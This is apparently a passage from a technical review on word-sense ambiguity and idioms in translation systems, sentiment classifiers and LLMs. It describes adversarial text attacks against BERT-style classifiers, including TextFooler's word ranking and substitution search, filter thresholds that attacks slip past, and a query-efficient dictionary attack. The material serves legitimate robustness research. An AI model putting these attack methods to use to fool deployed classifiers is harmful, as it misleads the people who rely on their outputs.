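The second half of the study handles this problem better. The researchers changed one adjective in a sentence without changing the homograph or its sense. The right sense is equally rare before and after the change, so rarity alone can't explain why a correct translation becomes wrong.

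They first filtered the test sentences. They hid the correct German noun in each human translation and had a German version of BERT fill the gap. If the sense BERT ranked most likely was wrong, they rejected the sentence because its context might not be clear enough. They also removed the 10% of sentences with the strongest bias towards a wrong sense, since the systems might mistranslate those anyway.

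They then introduced an adjective that was an attractor for one of the wrong senses, in one of four ways:

- inserting it before the homograph, as in "this first spring"
- replacing an adjective that described the homograph, so that "new spring" became "hot spring"
- inserting it before another noun, as in "the whole country"
- replacing an adjective that described another noun, so that "fallow winter" became "eternal winter"

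Adjectives are convenient because English allows them before most nouns, but many combinations make no sense, such as a "flying bat" in a sentence about baseball. The program therefore accepted an adjective only if the training data already contained it with that noun and, for homographs, only if the noun had the right sense there. This rule would allow a "huge bat" in baseball. The program also excluded comparatives, avoided placing two adjectives side by side, and used GPT-2, an early language model, to discard sentences that the change had made much less probable. About 500,000 changed subtitle sentences and 3.9 million changed news sentences remained.

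Unlike the Melbourne program in the 2017 contest, this program never queried the systems it was designed to mislead and used only statistics of their training data. Its successes are therefore evidence about those data, not just about the peculiarities of one network.

Success was also defined more strictly than a break in the contest. The system had to translate the homograph correctly in the original sentence and then, in the altered sentence, choose the particular wrong sense that the adjective favoured.

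One success used a sentence about a driver who "opens the boot" to take out flowers. The subtitle Transformer correctly translated "boot" as "Kofferraum", the luggage compartment of a car, but when "large" was added before "boot", it chose "Stiefel", the kind worn on the foot. In another sentence, musicians worked out all the bugs in their songs, and adding "nasty" changed the translation of "bugs" from errors to beetles.

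### How often the change worked

Adjectives next to the homograph were the most effective. For the final test, the researchers took 10,000 sentences changed in this way for each kind of text, choosing the adjectives whose raw counts most strongly favoured the wrong sense over the right one. Between 4.6% and 24.4% of these sentences produced the predicted error, depending on the system and the text, which was up to 4.25 times the rate for randomly chosen sentences. The subtitle systems were more vulnerable than the news systems, perhaps because subtitles are noisier training data.

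Each homograph could supply up to 1,000 of the 10,000 sentences, so as few as ten homographs could make up the whole set. The overall rates may therefore depend heavily on a few homographs.

An adjective's raw-count difference had a rank-biserial correlation of 0.26 to 0.44 with success. This means that when a successful change is paired with a failed one, the more biased adjective belongs to the successful change in 63% to 72% of pairs, ignoring ties. The researchers call these correlations strong, but only after lowering the threshold for a large effect to between 0.07 and 0.13 because successes are rare. This adjustment looks unnecessary, since the rank-biserial correlation compares one success with one failure at a time and so doesn't shrink when there are few successes. The correlations are clearly above zero but are better described as moderate.

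The changes may also have altered more than the researchers intended. Two bilingual judges read 1,000 of the changed sentences and 1,000 unchanged ones from the biased sets, and chose between two senses for each homograph. Their choices differed from the expected sense in 11.2% of the changed sentences and 11.5% of the unchanged ones. The adjectives therefore didn't make the sentences noticeably harder for people, though the wrong sense offered for unchanged sentences was random and should have been easier to rule out. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges rated the changed sentences slightly less natural (3.94 against 4.18), but their ratings showed little agreement.

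An error rate of 11% is not small when some success rates are below 5%. It covers all the sampled sentences, including those the systems handled well, so it doesn't show how many of the successes were real errors. At least one listed success is doubtful, because a human translator might well have made the same choice. A speaker about to leave says he will "write a (high) note", and adding "high" made the system switch from a slip of paper to a musical tone. The automatic labels also contain mistakes. The adjective "vampire" was added to baseball sentences because some training translations used the wrong German word for "bat".

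### Different systems, different mistakes

Systems trained on the same data mostly failed on different sentences, which suggests that the errors did not come only from the statistics of that data. The researchers compared the sets of successful changes using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sentences that fooled both systems by the number that fooled at least one. For systems of different types, the index was 10% to 18% on subtitles and 6% to 9% on news.

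They also trained a second Transformer for each kind of text with the same data and settings but different random starting values. The overlap index for the two Transformers' failures was 25% on subtitles and 12% on news. If both failed equally often, an index of 25% means that about 40% of each one's failures were shared.

Much of the variation therefore comes from chance in training. The data create many possible weak points, and each trained system ends up with a different subset of them. The Melbourne pairs, which transferred poorly from one convolutional network to another, fit this pattern. Testing a single trained classifier can show that it misreads "rocks", but a claim about the training data requires testing several classifiers trained on them.

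### Newer translation systems

Scherrer, Raganato and Tiedemann (2020) found in *The MUCOW word sense disambiguation test suite at WMT 2020* that translation systems had become fairly good at ambiguous words but had made no substantial progress since 2019. Errors of the "hot spring" kind persisted. In January 2022, both Google Translate and DeepL translated "plant" in "The energy comes from a distant plant" into Italian as "pianta", which means a plant that grows in soil.

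Campolungo, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information*, started from that example and reran the tests of biased and changed sentences on a newly trained Transformer. Emelin was one of the researchers, so this was not a fully independent check. On the biased sentences, the system chose the right sense in 71.4% of cases and the predicted wrong sense in 12.3%. The remaining sixth fell into neither category. On the changed sentences, the adjective caused the predicted error in 4.5% of cases and an error towards some other sense in only 0.4%, so the errors caused by adjectives were nearly always the predicted ones.

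They also tried to reduce the bias by training the system further on sentences with explicit sense labels. The predicted errors fell from 12.3% to 11.2% on the biased sentences and from 4.5% to 4.2% on the changed ones. Two existing systems, OPUS and mBART-50, could not be tested fairly because their training data included the test sentences.

Another practical limit of the bias measure is that it requires the training data, which are not always accessible, as Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) point out in *DIBIMT*. Their test does not need these data. It consists of 667 English sentences, each with an ambiguous noun or verb, and lists of good and bad translations in eight languages. The sentences come from dictionaries, so many use a word in an uncommon sense.

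A 2023 version of GPT-4 did best with 71% accuracy, ahead of DeepL with 66% and Google Translate with 57%. These figures exclude translations that matched neither list, which made up a quarter of GPT-4's translations. The low accuracies are consistent with the 96% that Emelin and colleagues measured on random sentences, because uncommon senses are rare in ordinary text.

On average, when a system chose a wrong sense, it chose the word's most common sense 51% of the time and a sense more common than the right one 76% of the time. The words in the test had 10.6 senses on average, and the right one ranked about fifth (5.4) in frequency. A system that picked wrong senses at random would choose a more common one in very roughly (5.4 − 1)/(10.6 − 1) = 46% of cases, and the most common one in about 10%. The systems therefore do prefer common senses, even if these estimates are crude.

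A similar skew exists between languages. "Angel" means "fishing rod" in German, and language models tend to interpret such lookalike words in the sense of the language with more training data, according to the literature review in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026). The review also describes a 2023 study by Iyer and colleagues in which very large language models matched or outperformed the best translation systems on ambiguous words.

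### Applying this to sentiment

In the "hot spring" error, a neighbouring word pulls the homograph towards the wrong sense. The predicted "rock" error would come from the ambiguous word's own bias, which the classifier fails to correct when the neighbouring words indicate something else. That is closer to the preference for common senses that Martelli and colleagues measured in translation. Their finding makes the hypothesis more plausible, but none of these experiments tested a sentiment classifier.

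The method of adding an adjective doesn't transfer directly to sentiment tests either. Adding "nasty" to the sentence about the musicians doesn't change the meaning of "bugs", so the correct translation of "bugs" stays the same. But "nasty" is itself evidence of a negative judgment. If a sentiment classifier's label changes, the adjective may have changed the reading of "bugs" or only added its own negative weight. A tester would need neutral words associated with one sense, such as "wooden" for a baseball bat.

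The biggest difference is that a sentiment label reveals less about the chosen sense than a translation does. "Quelle" shows that the system chose the water-source sense, but a sentiment label has only two values, and several senses can share one. If a classifier labels "the drummer is sick" negative, it may have treated "sick" as "ill" or "disgusting", or it may have ignored the word and relied on something else. A positive label is equally ambiguous when "sick" means "excellent", because the classifier may have relied on words like "drummer", which may be common in favourable reviews.

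Suppose a classifier misreads the ambiguous word in 30 of 100 test sentences but still labels 15 of those correctly because of the other words. It reads the word correctly in the remaining 70 sentences but mislabels 10 of them for other reasons. The tester counts 25 wrong labels, 10 of which have nothing to do with the ambiguous word, and misses the 15 misreadings that still led to correct labels.

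A translation can also fail to show which sense was meant. Martelli and colleagues describe an earlier test from which the researchers removed the German word "Stelle", which can mean a job or a place, because the English "position" covers both. Translation researchers can discard such words and still keep most of their candidates. But if sentiment researchers discarded every sentence whose label fits more than one sense, they would lose sentences like "the drummer is sick".

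## When a substitute word has the wrong sense

A program that generates test sentences by swapping in synonyms can also choose a synonym for the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "high school" becoming "tall school". In a film review, the same method could turn "a juicy role" into "a fecund role". The edit removes the praise, but the sentence keeps its "positive" label, so a classifier that no longer detects praise there is marked wrong.

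The Melbourne team in the 2017 contest removed garbled sentences and wrong labels by hand. Later programs generate thousands of test sentences and mostly rely on automatic filters, which are poor at detecting a change of sense.

### How the programs pick a substitute

TextFooler, a program from 2019, works much like many others. It starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly, deletes each word in turn, and ranks the words by how much the classifier's confidence changes. For the highest-ranked word, it finds the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of GloVe vectors that have been adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

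TextFooler then filters the candidate replacements. A candidate's vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's, and its part of speech must match, except that nouns and verbs may replace each other. TextFooler also uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a passage into a single vector, to compare the fifteen words around the change before and after the edit. It tries the candidates that pass, then moves on to the next word, until the classifier changes its label.

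Among other programs, PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet's synonyms, while BERT-Attack and BAE get theirs from BERT. BERT-Attack hides the word and uses BERT's predictions for the gap. BAE gives BERT the whole sentence and uses the words it rates as likely in that position. Yang and colleagues point out that relying on BERT is risky because "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "the food was ___".

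When a substitute changes the classifier's label, the program stops searching and records a classifier failure. A true synonym often leaves the label unchanged, while a word that changes the meaning is more likely to change the label, perhaps correctly. Invalid substitutions can therefore be much more common among the recorded failures than among the candidates.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review that TextFooler altered in this way. In the original, the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the new version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changes from positive to negative. "Motorbike" belongs to another sense of "ride", but "baffling" and "sappy" probably matter more to the label. Most readers would also call the new sentence negative,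 so BERT's answer is sensible even though it is counted as an error.

A shorter example contains only the sense error. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's prediction again switched to negative. "Gargantuan" is a synonym of "great" in the sense of "very large", which is not what the reviewer meant. Neither "negative" nor "positive" fits the new phrase well.

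### How many substitutes are synonyms

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them, so it can choose a substitute with the wrong sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits there, but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in the sense of pushing for something.

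One study examined 26,600 words that the PWWS attack had replaced in news items, causing a BERT classifier to get the topic wrong. An automatic tool chose the sense of each original word, which was used to check whether the substitute was a synonym in that sense. About three quarters of the substitutes had the wrong sense. According to the paper's main text, 75.4% came from another sense and 20.2% matched, while a table in its appendix gives 73.2% and 16.2% for the same attack. In one news item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage".

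These percentages are approximate, because the tool can pick the wrong sense and WordNet sometimes separates senses that most readers would treat as one. Still, the tool would have to be wrong most of the time for the majority of the substitutes to be valid.

For the other sources of candidates, Chiang and Lee counted what a list of 30 words contains on average. They used words that TextFooler had replaced in the same news data:

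| Source of the candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted GloVe vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The best source of substitute words provides about one synonym with the right sense for every five words replaced. In a headline about a private space team, the GloVe neighbours of "private" include "secretive", "undercover" and "soldier", which have the wrong sense.

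The last column is less clear-cut. Chiang and Lee consider most of the words in it unusable, but they did not ask people to judge them, and a word can fit a sentence without being a listed synonym. For example, BERT generated "announces" as a substitute for "sets" in "Team Sets Launch Date", and it works well in the headline.

The pattern also holds for film reviews. When TextFooler attacked a BERT classifier on the two-class version of the Stanford treebank, it made 3,599 substitutions. Only 34 (0.9%) were synonyms in the right sense, and 118 (3.3%) were synonyms in another sense. Another 206 were different forms of the same word, and the remaining 3,241 fit none of these categories.

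### Why similarity filters miss a wrong sense

TextFooler's word vectors don't depend on the sentence, so "recommend" and "urge" are equally similar in a film review and in travel advice.

Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on this similarity separates right-sense synonyms from several kinds of bad substitutes. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and about 0.5 for guessing. The filter scored 0.98 at excluding antonyms and at least 0.90 at excluding random words, but only 0.627 at excluding wrong-sense synonyms. For other forms of the same word, it scored 0.433, worse than guessing, because a form like "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most real synonyms are.

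A sentence encoder also processes the surrounding words, but it did no better. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text and compared the vectors before and after. Right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms lowered the similarity by the same amount, and antonyms by about as much. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, and many programs set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Two texts that share nearly all their words get similar vectors, and most of these encoders were not trained to tell such texts apart.

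Yang and colleagues try to prevent the "tall school" error when they choose candidates. Their program first checks whether two neighbouring words have a synonym as a phrase, so "high school" can become "secondary school". This is sensible, but their own examples also turn "machine learning" into "data mining", which is a different field. For single words, they use HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning, and accept only candidates that share at least one unit with the original. But an ambiguous word has units for several senses, so a candidate can pass by sharing a unit from the wrong one.

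Using two-word units also doesn't prevent bad substitutions in longer idioms. If a program replaces "rocks" with "stones" in "their marriage is on the rocks", the sentence loses the idiom and its negative judgment, so a classifier that doesn't label the new sentence negative hasn't misread an idiom.

### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the programs' changes had preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They considered an average of 4 acceptable. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the Genetic attack, which searches by repeatedly combining and altering candidate texts, averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had instead asked how "similar" the two texts were, which matters because people may call texts similar just because they differ in only a few words.

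The researchers then looked for thresholds that agreed with human judgment. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and they added a grammar checker. The table compares the ordinary TextFooler with this strict version on three sets of reviews:

| Reviews | Meaning preserved, ordinary | Meaning preserved, strict | Successful attacks, ordinary | Successful attacks, strict |
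|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym substitution when the substitutes preserve meaning and grammar. Ordinary attack success rates exaggerate the problem. But a strict filter also rejects some good substitutes, so false failures don't account for the whole drop on Rotten Tomatoes from 86.6% to 10.6%.

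The word-vector threshold, which cannot take the sentence into account, accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the strict version's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 11.6%.

In Chiang and Lee's counts for the news data, the strict version still made 171 substitutions that WordNet lists as synonyms, and 118 of them (69%) had the wrong sense. The share was 80% for the ordinary version and 82% for the unfiltered GloVe lists. The strict filter reduced the share of wrong senses only modestly, while the number of right-sense synonyms fell from 399 to 53.

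Another 43% of the strict version's substitutions only changed the form of a word. One changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a Rotten Tomatoes review, and BERT's label flipped. This is a weakness, but it has nothing to do with word senses. Many such changes are also ungrammatical, and the grammar checker misses them. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker found fewer than one error per text.

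### People against programs

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares substitutes chosen by people with those chosen by programs. In the study, 43 online workers altered 170 IMDb reviews. They could replace single words but not add or delete any. They saw a RoBERTa classifier's prediction after each change and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. Four programs attacked the same classifier on the same reviews. Other workers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results.

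| | Reviews that fooled the classifier | Of these, original sentiment kept | Average queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query counts cover only successful reviews that kept their sentiment. They also leave out the queries used to produce the highlighting that showed people which words influenced the classifier most.

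People needed far fewer attempts, but in 42% of their successes they had changed the review's sentiment, so the classifier was arguably right to change its label. Reversing the sentiment is the easiest way to change the label, and live feedback may tempt people to do it. Among the successful reviews that kept their sentiment, those by people were not significantly more natural than those by the programs. A human author therefore doesn't guarantee a valid test sentence, at least when the author is trying to fool a classifier.

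TextFooler's 93% doesn't contradict the low ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, because the two studies measured different things. A long review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly negative. In one of the 170 reviews, the writer complains about "one of the dullest movies" they have ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and SememePSO changed it to "deepest". Either phrase would be praise on its own, yet the raters gave both altered reviews the most negative score possible, evidently because of the surrounding text.

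The classifier's positive label was an error in both cases. The error shows that one misplaced word of praise can outweigh the rest of a complaint, but not that the classifier misunderstood a synonym of "dull". Anyone interpreting such a test therefore needs to check separately whether the correct label stayed the same and whether the substitute kept the original word's meaning.

A follow-up by Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, compared the frequency of original and substitute words in the reviews that had kept their sentiment. The words that people removed were typically about 1.8 times as frequent in the classifier's training data as the words they put in. For the programs, the ratio ranged from about 4.5 for Genetic to 12 for TextFooler. As with the Melbourne program's synonyms, a classifier may therefore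 fail on a machine-written sentence because of a rare word, such as "galling" in place of "annoying".

### A dictionary of attacks from 2025

Automatic checks have changed little since then. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, attack a BERT sentiment classifier with a dictionary of substitutions prepared in advance. They build the dictionary by running a modified TextFooler on IMDb reviews that contain any of 200 frequent words and recording which substitutions change the label. A substitution's score rises with how much it lowers the classifier's confidence and how often it has worked, and falls as the sentence vectors become less similar. The attack tries the highest-scoring substitutions first. It succeeded on 99.7% of the texts with an average of 27 queries.

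A substitute must have the same part of speech as the original, but neither this rule nor the similarity score shows which sense of the word is meant. One effective substitution in the dictionary replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". The words are close in meaning when they describe a clever person, but a brilliant performance is an excellent one, and calling it "brainy" is much fainter praise. Enhos and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which rewards substitutions for past success, sometimes favours ones that noticeably change the meaning.

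Five native speakers who teach English labelled 100 of the altered texts. On average, each teacher's labels matched the originals on 95.6 of them, so few of the classifier's apparent errors were due to a real change in sentiment. But the teachers rated the altered texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 on average, and often called the altered texts "clunky" or "unnatural". As in the 2021 comparison, the changes preserved sentiment better than meaning.

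The paper's defence uses the dictionary in reverse. If a text contains a known substitute, the defence puts back the words that the substitute may have replaced and takes a majority vote among the classifier's labels for the different versions. Against other programs' attacks, it changed 22.1% of the altered words, and 78.7% of these changes restored the exact original. An earlier defence, FGWS, changed 68.9% and restored 42.0% of those. By these rates, the paper's defence restored 17% of all altered words and FGWS 29%, although Enhos and colleagues present their defence's higher precision as progress in recovering the original text.

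A defence of this kind could also interfere with a test of ambiguous words. If it turns an unaltered "brainy thriller" into a "brilliant thriller", the label depends partly on a word the tester never used. A tester would do better to examine the classifier first with the defence switched off.

### Irony on purpose

Synonym programs are meant to keep a word's meaning but often fail. In *IAE*, Yi and Huang (2024) deliberately replace a negative word with a positive one, so the wording becomes praise while the writer's judgment stays negative. In one Chinese example, a "terrible goalkeeper" who let in six goals becomes a "talented" one. "Talented" keeps its normal sense, and the reader can tell from the six goals that the praise is ironic.

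The program finds a noun and the adjective that evaluates it, then looks up positive adjectives that occur with the same noun. So a "disgusting" man becomes "elegant" rather than "delicious", even though the Chinese word for "delicious" is an antonym of the word for "disgusting". A simple language model picks the most probable version of the sentence. The program then adds a general remark such as "It is really praiseworthy", giving priority to one that causes a practice classifier to make an error.

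On 500 negative reviews from the Chinese takeaway platform Meituan, the irony lowered BERT's accuracy from 93.4% to 37.0% when the practice classifier was also a BERT model. (The paper's text gives the starting accuracy as 89.8%.) With other practice classifiers, BERT's accuracy was 46% or 54%. The added remark also looks like praise, so the replaced adjective may not be the only cause of these errors.

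To check the labels, four native speakers judged a mixture of 100 ironic reviews that had fooled a classifier and 100 unaltered ones, with a fifth person deciding ties. The judges confirmed the negative label for 86 of the ironic Meituan reviews and 91 of the originals. For Amazon, the figures were 84 and 90. Including unaltered reviews was a good idea, because it shows that star ratings are imperfect labels even before anyone edits the text. The irony seems to have made another five or six labels per hundred wrong. The classifier may have been right in roughly one in seven of its apparent failures.

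Irony also needs something in the text that contradicts the praise. Yi and Huang give the example of a review that calls the food unpalatable and recommends another restaurant. If "unpalatable" becomes "delicious", nothing in the review contradicts the praise, and they say the sentiment changes completely. They blamed 38 of 100 sampled unsuccessful examples on this kind of weak connection with the context.

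### What strict filters throw away

Strict filters are useful because a failure on an invalid test sentence tells us little about the classifier, but they also discard good sentences. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 substitutions, of which 900 keep the correct label and 100 change it. The classifier changes its answer on 45 of the valid ones and 60 of the invalid ones. The program then reports 105 failures, 57% of which are false because the substitution changed the correct label.

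A strict filter lets through a third of the valid substitutions and a tenth of the invalid ones. If the classifier fails at the same rates as before, 15 genuine failures and 6 false ones remain. False failures drop to 29% of the total, but the filter also removes 30 of the 45 genuine ones.

The missing 30 may be the most useful for testing ambiguity. Changing "this album is excellent" to "this album is sick" keeps the label and tests whether the classifier recognises the slang. But the vector for "sick" reflects all its uses, including the many about illness, so its similarity to "excellent" is unlikely to reach 0.9. The contest organisers' "mad" pair would probably fail a strict word filter for the same reason. Filters that reject improbable sentences, like the GPT-2 check in the translation experiment, may also penalise slang and unusual uses. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Chiang and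 Lee measured how many ambiguous uses their filters removed.

A filter that requires the same meaning is unsuitable when a substitution is supposed to change the label, as in "this band is on the rocks". Chiang and Lee recommend determining the word's sense before choosing a synonym from WordNet, which would prevent many of the errors in PWWS. For slang and idioms that the dictionary doesn't cover, people still have to decide what the new sentence means. Similarity scores can help them choose which candidates to read first, as long as they don't discard low-scoring sentences unread.

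## How recent language models read idioms and ambiguous words

In 2017, Li and colleagues worried that a classifier would learn "rock" as a word of praise and miss the idiom "on the rocks". Today's language models learn from far more text, so they could make the opposite mistake. A model may have seen the idiom so often in training that it interprets "on the rocks" as "in trouble" even in a sentence about someone sitting on actual rocks.

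Six studies from 2024 to 2026 examine how language models read idioms and ambiguous words. None of them tests whether models can label sentiment, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. A model can label sentiment correctly without reading the phrase correctly, and vice versa.

### Figurative by default

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects. The languages include Chinese, Russian, Kazakh and Yoruba, but not English. Native speakers chose the idioms and wrote a sentence using each one figuratively. For the idioms that also have a literal use, about 80% of them, they wrote a second sentence using it literally. GPT-5 drafted a short dialogue for each use, which the native speakers revised or, in three of the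 languages, rewrote almost completely.

In the main test, the model gets a sentence or dialogue and chooses among four meanings of the idiom: the figurative one, the literal one and a wrong version of each. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A separate test measures the default reading. It presents the idiom without context and offers only the figurative and literal meanings, both of which are correct. A model without a preference would choose each about half the time.

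| Model | Chose the figurative meaning without context | Figurative uses read correctly | Literal uses read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 96.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 78.7% | 84.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-3 (4B) | 66.7% | 32.8% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 66.1% | 76.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 57.4% | 29.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
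| Mixtral (8×7B) | 48.9% | 50.8% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 47.5% | 48.0% | 38.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 recognised more than nine in ten figurative uses but only about half of the literal ones. Guessing among the four answers would score 25%, and ruling out the two wrong versions before guessing would score 50%. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the three languages with the most training text, GPT-5.2 fell below 50% on literal uses, recognising 35% of them and 97% of figurative uses. Gemini recognised 40% and 99%.

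The literal questions may also be harder. Native speakers answered the questions for a random tenth of the idioms in nine of the languages and got 97% right for figurative uses and 89% for literal ones. Gemini scored 95% and 59% on the same sample. People therefore find literal uses slightly harder too, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap between Gemini's two scores. Some questions were flawed because the annotators wrote the answer options for the dialogues, and the literal option did not always suit the separate sentence. Almheiri and colleagues mention Japanese in particular, which also had the lowest human score (88%).

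They argue that a strong default toward figurative readings makes models worse at reading literal uses. Mixtral, which had no such default, was indeed the most accurate on literal uses, at 64%, but DeepSeek-R1 had no default either and scored only 39%. Across all nine models, the correlation between the default and literal accuracy is slightly positive (0.18), mainly because weak models did badly on everything. The results fit the argument better among models that recognize the idioms. Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5.2 follow the expected order, though only 2.4 points separate them on literal uses.

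Mixtral's result may also be partly due to its having learned fewer idioms. When the researchers asked for an idiom's figurative meaning without any context, Mixtral answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2 and 95% for Gemini. A model that hasn't learned an idiom can use only the individual words, which helps when the use is literal. However, a model can learn most of the idioms and still recognize most literal uses. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, Mixtral identified the figurative meaning of 77% of the idioms, and it read 67% of the literal uses and 79% of the figurative ones correctly. The average of those last two figures is 73%, compared with 69% for Gemini and 66% for GPT-5.2.

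### Why the default usually pays off

Almheiri and colleagues suspect that the default comes from training text in which idioms mostly have their figurative meaning. Their explanation is again skewed training data, but here the skew is in how the whole expression is used rather than in how the word "rock" is used.

In ordinary text, the figurative reading is usually correct. When Williams and colleagues matched idioms in British sentences, about one match in 18 was false. If that match is a literal use and the other 17 are figurative, then at the accuracies in the table, GPT-5.2 would read 89% of such a sample correctly and Mixtral 52%. With equal numbers of literal and figurative uses, the figures would be 72% and 58%. A developer who tests on ordinary text could therefore easily miss GPT-5.2's weakness with literal uses.

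A model that reads idioms figuratively by default would detect praise or criticism where there is none, which is the reverse of the 2017 prediction. It might read "in the bag" as a sign of success in "I looked in the bag, it was full of fish", as an idiom lexicon with one polarity per entry would.

Longer context helped. Average accuracy across all models was about 54% for single sentences and 59% for dialogues. Some of this gain may come from answer options that fitted the dialogues better.

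### English idioms in an unchanged form

A model can sometimes recognise a literal use of an idiom without understanding the sentence, because writers tend to change the idiom's wording when they mean it literally. For example, "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" can't mean that he died, since the idiom doesn't allow "tin". Most literal uses in the MAGPIE collection contain such changes.

*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) removes this clue by keeping each idiom in the same form in every sentence. Its data set, DICE, has 402 English expressions and 2,066 sentences, half literal and half figurative. For "against the grain", a literal sentence is about carpenters sanding wood, and a figurative one is about a woman who gave in out of duty. The figurative sentences come from existing collections. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and four people with university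 training in linguistics discarded any that could still be read figuratively. Some idioms, such as "set eyes on", were dropped entirely because the annotators considered a literal use impossible.

The models had to label each use as literal or figurative. Mi and colleagues then counted the expressions for which a model labelled every sentence correctly. The table gives averages over three wordings of the question, without a worked example:

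| Model | All figurative sentences correct | All literal sentences correct | All sentences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 82% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 71% | 49% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 78% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 93% | 25% | 22% |

The older and smaller models favoured the figurative reading. Llama 2 labelled all figurative sentences correctly for 93% of the expressions, but all literal ones for only 25%. Llama 3.1 (405B) and GPT-4o did about equally well on both readings. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o did better on the literal reading, 87% to 75%.

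Mi and colleagues take the low figures in the last column as a sign that models don't use context effectively, which is too strong a conclusion for the best models. An expression has about five sentences on average, and one mistake makes the whole expression count as wrong. Llama 3.1 labelled 88.5% of the individual sentences correctly. If its errors fell at random, it would get every sentence right for about 53% of the expressions, and it reached 60%. The strict score therefore mostly reflects an error rate of one sentence in nine, rather than an additional failure to apply the same knowledge consistently.

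Oddly, GPT-4o shows no figurative default in 2024, while GPT-5.2 shows a strong one in 2026. The languages differ, and DICE contains only idioms with a clear literal use. The wording of the question may also matter. The DICE prompt asks whether a use is "literal" or "figurative", so it mentions the literal reading, while Almheiri and colleagues ask only what the phrase means. A request for a sentiment label doesn't mention literal readings either, so their results may better predict what happens in a sentiment test, even though none of their idioms are English.

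An expression's frequency in ordinary text did not reliably predict whether models read it correctly. Mi and colleagues estimated frequencies from a web corpus of 52 billion words. For more frequent expressions, models tended to do better on literal uses and worse on figurative ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that models were trained on both uses of common expressions and then lean towards the literal reading. If so, more exposure to an idiom does not always strengthen a model's tendency to read it figuratively.

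*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) is a much larger collection, with over 190,000 examples of more than 12,000 idioms. Models of the GPT-4 class wrote many of the examples, and automatic checks filtered them. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on this data to detect figurative uses, reached 92.6% accuracy, but a simple bag-of-words classifier already reached 86.5%. Some of that success is legitimate, because words like "illness" and "yard" help show whether someone who "kicked the bucket" died or literally kicked a bucket. But the machine-written sentences may also contain telltale wording that human-written ones would lack.

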